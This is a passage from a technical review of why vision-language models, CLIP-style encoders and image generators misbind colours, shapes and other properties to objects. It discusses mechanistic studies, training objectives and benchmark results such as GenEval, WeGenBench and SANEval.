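| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% | 29% |

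About half the gap remained in the original tests, and usually more in the later ones. This may be partly because the repair is crude. Averaging blurs the differences between scenes, and overwriting a whole vector can remove useful information. The researchers could measure this damage by applying the same repair to varied scenes, where a harmless repair should make no difference. Later layers may also restore the wrong position.

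Assouel and colleagues suggest that LLaVA-1.5 7B improved least because its position IDs were imprecise even in varied scenes. This can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen2.5-VL 7B was far more accurate than LLaVA-1.5 13B in varied scenes but recovered no more of the difference.

The third stage may also fail. A model that has the right position must still find the object's tokens and read off the right colour and shape. Simple misperception is less likely to explain the remaining gap in the 3 by 3 grids, because the shared scenes use fewer colours and shapes and should, if anything, be easier to recognise.

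The improvement also has more than one possible explanation. The inserted vector came from scenes with the same correct position, so it gave the model the missing object's location. That would help a model with a weak index, but it would also help a model that had clear indices and selected the wrong object. The repair therefore shows that many errors arise at or before the selection stage, but not that weak indices cause them.

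The test also cannot distinguish binding errors from repetition. In the shared 3 by 3 grids, any mixture of two objects' features also correctly describes a third object. If the missing object is a red square and the model answers "red circle", it may have joined the wrong features or repeated an object already mentioned in the prompt.

Cui and colleagues amplified the encoder's layout signal across all the image tokens of photographs, which corrected up to 55% of the answers that models had previously got wrong. Because this change did not single out the right object, it is better evidence that a weak signal causes errors, although the questions were about where objects were, not what colour they were. The figure also leaves out any right answers that the amplification made wrong.

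### Matching voices to speakers

A video with several speakers requires a model to link what it hears with what it sees. Jung, Jang and Chung (2026), in *Who Says What*, studied this in four audio-visual models. Their test videos showed four animals, one in each corner. The animals spoke in random order, and each said the name of a country. The model had to complete a sentence such as "Japan is said by the".

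The models used two kinds of index, a temporal ID for when something was said and a position ID for where an animal was. Suppose the tiger in the top right corner speaks fourth and says "Japan". The model converts "Japan" into "fourth", then "fourth" into "top right", and then retrieves "tiger" from that position. The second step is harder than the corresponding step for a still picture because the model has to translate between two kinds of index instead of only choosing among positions.

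This is also where the models failed. Because the models did poorly on the plain question, Jung and colleagues obtained correct examples by first telling the model which animals had said the other three countries. They then compared the model's vectors with and without this help. Without it, the temporal ID was about as clear, but the speaker's position ID was much weaker. Inserting average head outputs from the helped trials had little effect at the first step but improved accuracy at the second.

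Naming three of the animals makes this result less decisive than it looks, because a model can then choose the fourth by elimination, without linking any sound to any animal. The position ID is then bound to be clearer, and reinserting it gives the model the location of the answer. The comparison does show that the models had usually recognised when the word was spoken and went wrong afterwards.

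If the main problem is a missing link between sound and position, supplying that link should help. Jung and colleagues used a separate program to draw a red box around whoever was speaking. Without further training, this raised Qwen2.5-Omni's score from 44.9% to 45.6% on one test of real conversations and from 39.0% to 41.9% on another. But it lowered video-SALMONN2+'s scores on two of the three multiple-choice tests, by 0.1 and 2.6 percentage points.

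After brief training on 400 synthetic videos with such boxes, Qwen2.5-Omni reached 48.8% on the first test and 44.3% on the second. The same training without boxes brought it to 46.9% on the first test, so roughly half of the gain there came from the training alone. The boxes probably do give the models information they lacked about who is speaking, since drawing them around people who were not speaking slightly lowered accuracy. But most errors remained even with the speaker marked, which suggests that the models often fail to use the box or get these questions wrong for other reasons.

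### How image training changes text binding

Learning from images can also change how a model binds items in text. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on texts that described up to eight coloured shapes and linked each to a label. To give the label of the red shape, for example, the model had to find the red shape and then its label. It learned to do this perfectly for up to eight shapes but was right only 37.2% of the time on longer lists.

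They then trained it on pictures of the shapes, followed by a mixture of pictures and text, still with no more than eight items. Accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5%. Using Gur-Arieh and colleagues' method, they found that the original model retrieved items almost entirely by position, while the new one relied mainly on content. They call this symbolic binding, and it corresponds to the lexical mechanism. They explain the change by noting that a red circle can appear anywhere in a picture, so the model can't use position to find it and has to learn to match content instead.

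Pictures also take up many more tokens than short descriptions, so the model might have benefited from longer inputs alone. To test this, Buzeta and colleagues spread the text out with meaningless tokens. This raised the text-only model to 57.5%, so longer inputs may explain more than half of the improvement but probably not all of it. Combining pictures and meaningless tokens gave 83.6%.

Large models show a similar but uneven shift. In three generations of Qwen, the vision-language versions had a higher ratio of symbolic to positional binding than the text-only versions. The next table compares this difference with the improvement on a text task in which the model had to identify a person from the food they like and then say where that person lives.

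| Generation | Change in the ratio | Accuracy, text-only version | Accuracy, vision-language version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 1.38 to 1.50 | 30.6% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.22 to 1.28 | 34.5% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3 | 1.82 to 2.46 | 48.2% | 63.5% |

Qwen3 changed most on both measures, but Qwen2's accuracy hardly changed even though its ratio rose more than Qwen2.5's. Three pairs of models cannot show that the shift in binding caused the improvement, especially since the versions may differ in more than their exposure to images. Even in the small transformer, the strategy depended on the vision encoder and varied between training runs that started from different random values, as Buzeta and colleagues acknowledge in a longer version of the paper.

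Vision-language models index objects by position, although training on pictures makes text binding less positional. These findings are compatible because a model can use an object's position only after it has found the object by matching the description to the picture. This matching is the first stage in Assouel and colleagues' account.

### Whether interference causes the index to fail

Shared features could also do the most harm in that first stage. If the picture contains a red circle and a blue square as well as a red square, finding the red square's index is itself a conjunction search. Haputhanthri and colleagues found that attention then also goes to the objects that share a feature with the target, and a head that attends to all three objects will retrieve a mixture of their position IDs.

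On this reading, interference between features causes errors by making the index faulty. Assouel and colleagues wrote in the earlier version of their paper that it was unclear why shared features degrade position IDs, but in the conference version they attribute the failures to interference during ID retrieval. The later explanation resembles McMaster and colleagues' account of human swap errors, in which people remember the cue imprecisely and select the wrong item.

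Models can lose track of which item is which even when the items share no features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used different words for every item, and the positional mechanism still became unreliable in the middle of long lists. Feng and Steinhardt could make a model confuse two pairs by moving only their IDs closer together. The index view therefore predicts some errors that interference between features does not, especially between neighbours in a long list of dissimilar items. In varied scenes, Qwen2-VL fell from 99% to 79% as the grid grew from nine to sixteen objects. This looks like an example, but the sixteen objects had only nine colours and nine shapes between them, so some features were shared.

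Researchers could separate the explanations by changing the feature codes and the position IDs independently in the same scenes. They would first push the feature codes of similar objects further apart and let the model compute its position IDs as usual. They would then repeat this with the IDs held at their original values. Finally, they would leave the codes alone and strengthen the IDs, without providing information about which ID was correct.

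| Intervention | If interference weakens the index | If interference mixes the features directly | If the index fails for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate the feature codes | Fewer errors | Fewer errors | Little change |
| Separate the codes but hold the IDs fixed | Little change | Fewer errors | Little change |
| Strengthen only the IDs | Fewer errors | Little change | Fewer errors |

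The second intervention is the most informative because it shows whether clearer features help only through the index. The partial repairs so far suggest that more than one column may be true, and their relative importance may also differ between models. These tests require access to a model's internal vectors, so only the companies that build closed frontier models can run them on those models.

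## The view that training does not teach binding

Models may also misbind because their training rarely requires them to bind correctly. If a model can match pictures to captions using only a list of what each contains, it gains almost nothing by recording which colour goes with which shape. Researchers developed this explanation for CLIP, but it also matters for systems that reuse CLIP's encoders. LLaVA-1.5 processes pictures with CLIP's image encoder, and some image generators encode prompts with its text encoder.

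### What contrastive training rewards

CLIP learns from batches of images and captions. For each image, it compares the right caption with all the others in the batch. If s_ij is the similarity of image i and caption j, the loss for image i is

loss(i) = −log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σⱼ exp(s_ij / τ) ]

Here τ sets how much weight the loss gives to wrong captions that score close to the right one, and a similar loss applies to each caption. The loss is small when the right caption scores well above the others in the batch, so what CLIP learns depends on which other captions are there.

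If a picture shows a black dog on a red sofa, and the other captions in the batch describe a wedding, a bridge and a bowl of soup, the words "dog" and "sofa" are enough to find the right caption. The model would need to match each colour to its object only if another caption said something like "a red dog on a black sofa", and such captions almost never turn up by chance. If every caption named two different objects with a different adjective each, drawn with equal probability from 1,000 nouns and 100 adjectives, there would be about 4.9 billion possible captions, and only one would be the swapped version of the right one. With 10,000 other captions in each batch, the swapped version would appear about once in half a million batches. Swaps are more common in real captions, which repeat popular words, but they are still rare.

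In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) shuffled the words in the captions of two standard datasets and, in other tests, cut the images into pieces and rearranged them. Most models still matched images and captions correctly almost as often as before. This shows that a model can do the matching task without binding, but it doesn't prove that this is why CLIP fails to bind.

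Three tests from 2022 revealed a weakness in binding that ordinary matching scores had not shown. *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis and colleagues) used controlled scenes with two objects to test binding and generalisation to new combinations together. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues) used 400 pairs of captions with the same words in a different order, such as a tree in a shopping cart and a shopping cart in a tree. None of the models tested matched captions to pictures much better than chance. Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a much larger test, with 28,748 questions about attributes alone. For example, a model might have to choose between a crouched cat with an open door and an open cat with a crouched door. CLIP chose correctly in 62% of cases, where chance is 50%. But BLIP, which combines contrastive training with other objectives, reached 88%, so contrastive training does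 not rule out binding.

### Sums and products

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, divide binding into two abilities. A model has concept recognition if every colour and shape in a scene scores higher than every absent one:

lowest score of a present concept > highest score of an absent concept

Object recognition applies the same condition to whole objects. For a red square and a blue circle, "red square" and "blue circle" must both score higher than every other combination, including "blue square". A model binds if it meets both conditions.

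Whether a single vector can meet the second condition depends on how the model builds it. Take these two-number vectors for the separate features:

red = (1, 2), blue = (1, −2), square = (2, 1), circle = (3, −1)

A model could make an object's vector by adding its colour and shape vectors, or by multiplying them number by number. In both cases, the vector for a scene with two objects is the sum of the two objects' vectors.

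| How colour and shape combine | Red square, blue circle | Blue square, red circle |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | (3, 3) + (4, −3) = (7, 0) | (3, −1) + (4, 1) = (7, 0) |
| Multiplication | (2, 2) + (3, 2) = (5, 4) | (2, −2) + (3, −2) = (5, −4) |

Adding the feature vectors gives the two scenes the same total because both contain the same four features, so no later step can tell the scenes apart. Multiplication keeps them distinct and still builds each object from reusable parts.

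### Why a probe succeeds where matching fails

CLIP's actual vectors lie between these extremes. Using images of coloured animals, Uselis and colleagues estimated a vector for each object by averaging over the scenes that contained it in a given position. They then measured how much of the variation between two-object scenes the sums of these vectors explained. They repeated the measurement with vectors for separate concepts, and with object vectors from an untrained network.

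| Variation explained by | Captions | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of object vectors, CLIP | 92% | 84% |
| Sum of separate concept vectors, CLIP | 84% | 71% |
| Sum of object vectors, untrained network | 69% | 53% |

A list of concepts therefore accounts for most of the variation, but the objects explain another 8 percentage points of it for captions and 13 for images. This extra part contains the binding information. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted the concept vectors from each scene, a probe (a simple classifier trained on the vectors) still identified the objects in 99% of captions and 85% of images. When they subtracted the object vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to 4% or less.

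High probe accuracy is weaker evidence of learned binding than it looks. Probes also recognised objects from the untrained networks' vectors, in 60% of captions and 71% of images, because a large network preserves much of its input even before training. Probes on CLIP's image vectors reached 96%, so training accounts for some of that accuracy.

A short calculation shows why this information may not help CLIP match a picture to its caption. Write the caption encoder's vector for each object as a colour part, a shape part and a remainder r that is specific to the combination. If V is the vector of an image with a red square and a blue circle, and the two captions' vectors are equally long, the score of the right caption minus that of the swapped one is proportional to

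V · (r_red square + r_blue circle − r_blue square − r_red circle)

Because the colour and shape parts cancel out, the right caption reliably scores higher only if the caption encoder's remainders point in the same directions as the image encoder's. A probe within one modality does not need this alignment, because it can learn whatever directions that encoder uses. If the two encoders use unrelated directions, the right caption will score higher about half the time, which is roughly CLIP's accuracy.

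Koishigarina and colleagues found such a mismatch. The directions that their probes used for images and for captions had a cosine similarity of only 0.20, 0.18 and 0.09 on three sets of scenes, where 1 means identical directions. They then trained a single matrix to transform the caption vectors, using captions with swapped properties as wrong answers. This raised the similarities to 0.65–0.78 and accuracy from 50–58% to 94–97%, without changing the encoders.

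The same method raised accuracy on attributes only from 63% to 69% on Yuksekgonul and colleagues' questions about real photographs. Misaligned vectors therefore explain most of the failure in simple scenes but much less of it in photographs.

Shared features cause errors here too. Uselis and colleagues edited CLIP's scene vectors by subtracting one object's vector and adding another's. The result was always closest to the intended new scene when the two objects in a rendered scene differed in both colour and shape, but only 38% of the time when they shared a colour or a shape. They suggest that the objects' overlapping vectors interfere, so the remedy may include both better training and less interference.

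### Whether the rule extends to new combinations

Two encoders could agree on combinations they have never seen if both followed the same simple rule for combining a colour and a shape into an object. Uselis and colleagues call the mapping from a scene's contents to its vector the "binding function". They call it simple if a small network can learn it from some combinations and predict the vectors of others, and complex if each combination has quirks that must be memorised.

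They trained networks of many sizes to predict CLIP's vectors from a list of which concepts belonged to which object, and tested them on scenes containing only new combinations. They then used probes to check what the predicted vectors contained.

| Encoder | Concepts recognised | Objects recognised |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, images | 97% | 17% |
| CLIP, captions | 100% | 21% |
| DINOv2, images | 100% | 10% |

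These are the best results across all sizes, and two other kinds of predictor did no better. CLIP's vectors for a red square, a red circle and a blue square therefore help little in predicting the part of its vector that identifies a blue circle.

The test is limited because complexity depends on the type of predictor, as Uselis and colleagues acknowledge, and because the image sets contained at most 96 combinations, which may be too few to reveal a rule. The captions covered 400 combinations and gave a similar result, so a shortage of examples is probably not the whole explanation. Koishigarina and colleagues did not test their matrix on new combinations, so although it worked well, it may align only the objects it has learned.

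### Small models that learned to bind

Uselis and colleagues also trained pairs of encoders from scratch to see whether binding could generalise at all. One encoder turned a scene of up to two objects into a single vector, and the other did the same for a query about a concept or an object. As in CLIP, training raised the similarity between matching scenes and queries. The researchers varied the share of possible objects that appeared in training and tested the models on scenes containing only objects left out of training.

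With 400 possible objects, the models reliably recognised new ones after training on about half of the set. With 2,500 or more, training on about 30% was enough. In the largest test, with 125,000, accuracy on new objects jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as coverage rose from 30% to 40%. Larger sets required a smaller share of the objects but a larger number of them, from about 200 to tens of thousands. Concept recognition generalised much earlier than object recognition.

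These scenes were sequences of tokens in which markers separated the objects, so the models did not have to find them. Uselis and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on pictures of coloured squares with coloured borders. The main results held, even when the squares overlapped and the pictures were noisy.

The researchers attribute the success to wider coverage, but unlike CLIP's training, theirs also deliberately included wrong answers that swapped features between the objects in a scene. Listing the concepts in the scene was therefore not enough to minimise the loss. The models still failed at low coverage, so these wrong answers were not enough by themselves. The experiment doesn't show whether wide coverage would be enough without them.

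The models that generalised also had simple binding functions. Uselis and colleagues compared three formulas for predicting a scene's vector:

- Addition only: the sum of all the colour and shape vectors.
- Products within objects: the same sum, plus each object's colour vector multiplied by its shape vector.
- One product across the scene: the same sum, plus the product of all four colour and shape vectors.

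Addition recovered the concepts but not the objects. Both formulas with products recovered new objects as well, and the product across the scene did best. The product across the scene works because it uses different vectors for the first and second objects, so "red" in first place is not the same as "red" in second place. Position then shows which features belong together, much as it does in the index view. Without separate vectors, a red square with a blue circle would give the same product as a blue square with a red circle, because both scenes have the same four features and the order of multiplication makes no difference.

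Across about 500 trained models, those that handled new objects best were also the ones this formula described best. This correlation does not prove that the products caused the generalisation. The same formula failed to recover objects from the vectors of CLIP and DINOv2.

*Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers a proof that no CLIP-like space can represent both basic content and the binding of attributes. The proof defines the best position for a two-object scene as the one as close as possible to both objects and as far as possible from all others, and concludes that this must be the sum of the two objects' vectors. But a model only has to rank the right objects first to answer correctly, and many other arrangements allow that. Even a sum of object vectors can distinguish swapped scenes if each object's vector contains a product of that object's features.

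The small models recognised both concepts and objects, which counts against the broad claim that content and binding are incompatible. This does not refute Kang and colleagues' proof, because the proof also requires pictures of the same object with different attributes to be more alike than pictures of different objects. Uselis and colleagues did not require this.

### Measuring binding in bits

Researchers need a measure of binding that does not depend on how a model answers questions. Huang, Li and colleagues, in *The Binding Problem in Vision Models*, first proposed a score based on the angles between the subspaces that represent different concepts. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang and colleagues replaced it with a measure from information theory:

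binding information = H(O) − H(O | Z)

O is the object code, which lists the combinations present in the image, and Z is the model's representation of the image. H(O) is the uncertainty about the objects without Z, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once Z is known. The researchers estimate H(O | Z) from the errors of a probe that predicts the objects from Z. The probe cannot predict better than the information in Z allows, so the result is a lower bound on how much information Z carries about the objects.

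The amount of information recovered depends heavily on the type of probe. The table shows how much of the 39.9 bits in the 18-object images each probe recovered from DINOv2's summary vector. The quadratic probes multiply pairs of numbers from the vector. The version with shared parts uses the same component for "red" in red squares and red circles, and the same component for "square" in red squares and blue squares.

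| Probe | Bits recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5.7 | 14% |
| Quadratic with shared parts | 15.5 | 39% |
| Quadratic | 17.9 | 45% |
| Deep network | 19.4 | 49% |

Most of the recoverable information therefore has a multiplicative form, and much of it uses parts that objects have in common. Uselis and colleagues' formula with products failed on a smaller version of DINOv2, but the two tests measured different things. Huang and colleagues tested their probes on new sets of familiar objects, so the probes had already learned to detect every combination. Fitting the probe with shared parts to images without red squares, and then testing whether it detects red squares, would show whether the parts follow a general rule.

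The measure also provides little evidence that learning from captions leaves an encoder with less binding information. On images with up to seven colours and seven shapes, CLIP's vectors contained 48% of the binding information beyond what a feature list provides, compared with 42% for DINOv2, which learned from images alone. A version of CLIP with a higher image resolution reached 56%. Resolution therefore also limits the binding information in CLIP's vectors, and changing the training captions alone might not remove that limit.

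### Training on near misses

If the wrong captions in a batch are too easy, training can include harder ones. Yuksekgonul and colleagues added captions with rearranged words, along with images that closely resembled one another. Koishigarina and colleagues report that the resulting model, NegCLIP, scored 71% on the questions about attributes and 81% on those about relations, up from 63% on both. Their own matrix scored 69% and 82%, so most of the improvement did not require retraining the encoders.

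Training already gives vision-language models that write text a stronger incentive to bind than it gives CLIP. Suppose a model must complete "a red" for a picture of a red square and a blue circle. If it represents the picture only as a list of concepts, "square" and "circle" are equally likely, which adds one bit to its loss on each such caption. The shortcut that explains CLIP's failure is therefore less useful to these models, and their remaining errors need some further explanation.

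To test what these models learn from near misses, Chodavarapu trained three of them on 1,996 of his three-option questions about positions, colours, counts and parts. A wrong option might be the opposite direction or another object's colour. In his first attempt, 97% of the tokens included in the loss were image placeholders, so the models learned almost nothing about the answers and performed worse elsewhere. He corrected this and repeated the training three times for each model.

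The clearest improvement was on an independent benchmark's questions about the relative positions of objects. Chodavarapu asked each two-option question with the options in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or second.

| Model | Before training | All question types | Position questions only | Other types only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 57.6% | 60.8% | 64.5% | 57.6% |
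| LLaVA-NeXT | 62.8% | 85.9% | 87.1% | 66.1% |
| Idefics2 | 63.8% | 69.8% | 68.7% | 66.1% |

Most of the gain came from the position questions. Some of it generalized, since LLaVA-NeXT made about two thirds of the gain on directions that had appeared in training only as wrong answers. But the gain depended heavily on the question format. When the models had to judge statements about positions as true or false, training on position questions improved LLaVA-NeXT by only about 3 percentage points and did not improve the other two models. Training on all question types did not improve counting on the independent benchmark, and LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 53.3% to 48.2%.

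The two LLaVA models did not improve after training on colour questions, which are the closest to classic binding. LLaVA-1.5 went from 73.3% to 72.4%, and LLaVA-NeXT stayed at 79.0%. Both models' accuracy with a grey image rose by about 4 or 5 points, so they had learned to guess colours better from the wording. The test had only 105 colour questions, too few to exclude a small benefit.

The near misses may not even have caused the gains. LLaVA-1.5 scored 51.3% on Chodavarapu's own questions after training on the correct answers alone and 51.5% after the full method. But LLaVA-1.5 improved little in either case, and he did not repeat the comparison with LLaVA-NeXT, which improved much more.

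### Whether better binding must harm generalisation

Campbell and colleagues predicted in 2024 that fine-tuning on scenes with many objects would reduce binding errors only by replacing reusable codes with dedicated ones, and that the model would then generalise worse. They did not test this prediction, which they based on the trade-off that Frankland and colleagues describe.

Uselis and colleagues' small models are evidence against the prediction, because they learned to bind and could still recognise new combinations. In their formula, the sum preserves what red objects have in common and the product marks each combination, which suggests that a model can use both reusable and dedicated codes. But these models were trained from scratch on artificial scenes of one or two objects. For a large model that already relies on reusable codes, memorising the new training scenes might be easier than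 learning to bind.

There are some signs that improving binding can harm other abilities in larger models. Koishigarina and colleagues' matrix made CLIP slightly worse at classifying single objects. After Chodavarapu's training, LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to 62% of difficult questions about whether an object was present, up from 43%, although "yes" was correct only half the time. Training on the correct answers alone had a similar effect, so the increase looks more like a bias from narrow training than a loss of reusable codes.

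An experiment with one pretrained vision-language model could decide between the two accounts. Researchers would fine-tune copies of the model on crowded scenes that cover between 10% and 90% of the possible colour-shape combinations, then test them on scenes containing only the remaining combinations. They would also compare the models' vectors for single objects before and after fine-tuning, using Haputhanthri and colleagues' method for distinguishing reusable from dedicated codes.

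| Measure after training with wide coverage | If binding replaces reusable codes | If the model learns a general rule |
|---|---|---|
| Binding errors with trained combinations | Fewer | Fewer |
| Binding errors with new combinations | No improvement | Fewer |
| Recognition of single objects in new combinations | Worse | Little change |
| Similarity of objects that share a feature | Lower | Still high |

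The second row matters most because both accounts predict improvement on the combinations used in training. Training half the copies without swapped wrong answers would show whether wide coverage is enough for a model to learn to bind, or whether training must also penalise the shortcut.

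## Why image generators put properties on the wrong object

Some image generators encode their prompts with CLIP's text encoder, whose training rarely required it to bind properties to objects. Even a perfect encoding would not guarantee a correct picture, because the generator also has to put each property in the right place while the objects are still forming.

### From words to regions

Suppose the prompt is "a red book and a yellow vase". The text encoder is a transformer, so its layers copy information between the words' vectors. Some copying is necessary because the vector for "book" has to include something about red. But in CLIP's text encoder, each word's vector can receive information from every earlier word, so the vector for "vase" may include something about red as well as yellow.

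Won, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment*, examined this mixing in the encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older open generator. Most of the change happened in the first few layers. They conclude that early layers keep the words distinct and that deeper layers increasingly represent the whole sentence. Their plots come from a single prompt, so they don't show how common the mixing is.

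At each denoising step, each region of the picture draws on the prompt's word vectors through transformer attention. A word's attention map is the set of its weights across all the regions. Ideally, the maps for "red" and "book" cover one set of regions, and the maps for "yellow" and "vase" cover another. But in early steps the regions are mostly noise and contain little information about which object they will become, so the maps are often too wide. The table illustrates a possible result with invented weights.

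| Region | "book" | "red" | "vase" | "yellow" | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the book | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Red book |
| Border between the objects | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Either object in either colour |
| Middle of the vase | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.20 | Red vase |

Regions also exchange information, so a patch that has started to turn red can influence its neighbours. The risk of colouring the wrong object is greatest where objects overlap. *Divide-and-Denoise* (2026) presents a method that keeps objects from overlapping and also gets more of their colours right than the methods it was compared with. This result fits the explanation, although the method changes more than the overlap. Early mistakes are hard to undo because generators settle the overall layout in the first steps and mostly add detail afterwards.

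### Early repairs and newer designs

In 2023, Hila Chefer and colleagues published Attend-and-Excite, a repair that acts on attention maps without retraining the generator. The user marks the words for the objects, here "book" and "vase". At each early step, the method finds the highest weight in each word's map and calculates

loss = max over objects s of (1 − highest weight in the map of s)

The loss is large if any object has no region that attends strongly to it. The method then adjusts the unfinished picture z slightly in the direction that reduces the loss:

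z′ = z − α ∇loss

Here α sets the size of the adjustment. This mainly prevents missing objects, since nothing in the loss says which colour belongs to which object. Royi Rassin and colleagues added that information later the same year by using the grammar of the prompt to pair each adjective with its noun. In simplified form, with D as the distance between two words' maps, their loss for the example is

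loss = D(red, book) + D(yellow, vase) − average D between words from different pairs

Reducing it pulls the maps for "red" and "book" together and pushes both away from those for "yellow" and "vase".

Won and colleagues point out that these methods often need information about the specific prompt or a lot of extra computation. The methods also can't fully correct a mixed encoding. If the vector for "vase" already contains some red, directing attention to "vase" also brings in the red.

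Those repairs suit generators with a separate attention step from picture to text, which most leading ones no longer have. *LLaDA-Image* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a vision-language model encodes the prompt and a small connector translates its vectors for the generator. Text and image tokens then attend to one another in every layer, so the words' vectors can change in response to the emerging picture, whereas in older designs they stayed the same. This might help the generator keep track of which object is the book, but it also creates another way for the two objects' properties to get swapped.

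Captions have improved too. In *ConceptMix*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) sampled 1,000 captions from LAION, which many earlier generators were trained on, and kept the 882 that mentioned an object. On average, these covered only 2.75 of eight kinds of concept. Colours appeared in 476 captions, shapes in 24 and spatial relations in 20. Chen and colleagues had vision-language models write captions that described all the visible objects with their attributes and positions. If a caption gives the colours of several objects, a generator that swaps them does worse in training. Better encoders, joint attention and fuller captions arrived at around the same time, so it is hard to tell which helped binding most.

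### Why older benchmarks are saturated

GenEval, a benchmark from 2023, shows how poor binding used to be. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) describes it as a set of 553 templated prompts, with a binding task that specifies two objects in different colours. *DraCo* (2025) lists the scores of SDXL, a generator from 2023. SDXL produced both requested objects in 74% of pictures and gave a single object the right colour in 85%. If these successes were independent, about 53% of pictures (0.74 × 0.85 × 0.85) should have shown two correctly coloured objects, but only 23% did. Some of the gap may come from harder combinations of object and colour, but much of it probably reflects binding failures.

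*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) reports that the overall GenEval score has since risen from 0.61 to about 0.90 for recent models. The remaining errors are no longer a good guide to which generator is better, partly because some are mistakes by the object detector that GenEval uses to check pictures. The detector has stayed the same while the pictures have changed, so its results have become less reliable. *EPIC* (2026) reports disagreements with this detector in every category, including colour attribution. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) adds that developers may have tuned their models to GenEval because it is so heavily reused, and that its prompts may have leaked into training data.

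GenEval2 replaces the detector with a vision-language model that answers one question per part of the prompt. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports both the arithmetic and the geometric mean of the answers. When a prompt has many parts, one bad part lowers the geometric mean more than the arithmetic mean. If nine parts score 1 and the tenth scores 0.1, the arithmetic mean is 0.91 and the geometric mean is 0.79.

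### What a score of 0.97 means

*WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested current generators on much more varied prompts. A vision-language model answered a list of yes-or-no questions about each picture. The second column of the table gives the weighted average pass rate on prompts that test attribute binding. The third estimates joint success, the share of prompts for which every part is right, assuming nine questions per prompt (the benchmark's average) and independent errors.

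| Generator | Average pass rate | Estimated joint success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 0.97 | 76% |
| Nano-banana-2 | 0.97 | 76% |
| Seedream-4.5 | 0.95 | 63% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 0.90 | 39% |
| GLM-Image | 0.87 | 29% |

Errors probably cluster in difficult prompts, which would raise the true joint rates, but prompts that test binding may have more than nine questions, which would lower them. Either way, a pass rate of 0.97 allows for a mistake in a substantial minority of pictures. The rate also reflects more than binding, because the questions cover object presence, style and setting too.

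Liang and colleagues give examples of the remaining failures. Given a prompt for five musicians, each with a different instrument, GPT-Image-2 and Seedream-4.5 gave some instruments to the wrong player or left them out. When the prompt described a sneaker made of concrete beside one made of neon-orange yarn, GLM-Image and Z-Image-Turbo blended the two, while GPT-Image-2 kept them apart.

In ConceptMix, Wu and colleagues tested image generators on prompts that combined one object with k further concepts, such as a colour, a number, a texture or another object. A picture passed only if all k + 1 concepts were right. Pictures from DALL-E 3, the best generator they tested, passed 83% of the time with one further concept but only 8% with seven.

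Current generators have clearly improved, but by less than comparing that 8% with WeGenBench's 0.97 would suggest. If errors were independent, a generator that got each concept right 73% of the time would get all eight right in about 8% of pictures, so the fairer comparison is closer to 73% against 97%. The prompts and judges also differ.

The fall from 83% to 8% is still steeper than extra chances to fail would produce alone. A joint rate of 83% for two concepts implies about 91% for each, and eight independent concepts at 91% would all be right in about 47% of pictures. Each concept therefore became harder to get right as the prompt grew. Binding errors could be part of the reason, but so could omissions, and the score does not distinguish between them. The judge, GPT-4o, may also have contributed, because people gave DALL-E 3 much higher marks than GPT-4o did on a sample of pictures with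 seven further concepts.

### Adding more objects

A more recent test, *SANEval* (2026), varies the number of objects in the prompt and scores colour, shape and texture separately. The table shows some of its scores, which range from 0 to 1. Newer versions have replaced several of the generators tested.

| Property and generator | 1 object | 2 | 3–5 | 6–10 | More than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
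| Colour, GPT Image 1 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Colour, Seedream 3.0 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Colour, Imagen 3.0 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Shape, GPT Image 1 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Shape, Nano Banana | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

The prompts in the first column contain only one object, so its colour cannot go to another object, and the low scores there must come from something else, such as ignored properties or a strict judge. Only the further decline as objects are added could come from binding errors. Colour scores decline only slightly up to ten objects, except in Imagen 3.0. Shape scores decline much earlier, which fits how rarely LAION's captions mention shape.

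People also make more swap errors when there are more items to keep apart. The results for colour and shape are consistent with generators doing the same, but they would look much the same if generators left out more properties in crowded scenes. A better test would count how often a missing colour appears on another object.

Errors other than binding errors often account for many of an image generator's failures. *LogicVal* (2026) tests prompts that give the number of objects and a condition, such as five objects, at least two of them red. GPT-Image-2 satisfied 58% of one set of prompts. The model's score rose to 83% when the judge ignored the total number of objects, so in about 60% of its failures, only that number was wrong.

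Prompt length also strongly predicts accuracy. *IGenBench* (2026) tested ten generators on 600 infographics and found a rank correlation of −0.57 between prompt length and average accuracy. The amount of data to display mattered more than the length of the visual description. The correlation varied widely across generators, at −0.55 for GPT-Image-1.5 but only −0.20 for Nanobanana-Pro. Any prediction drawn from human binding errors has to be more accurate than one based on prompt length alone.

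### When learned associations win

Generators have particular trouble with unusual properties of unique objects. Won and colleagues wrote 504 prompts that contradict the familiar appearance of planets, landmarks and artworks, for example by asking for an octagonal Earth or a knitted *Mona Lisa*. Stable Diffusion 3.0 often drew the usual version instead. They describe this failure as

D_KL( p(picture | Earth, octagonal) ‖ p(picture | Earth) ) ≈ 0

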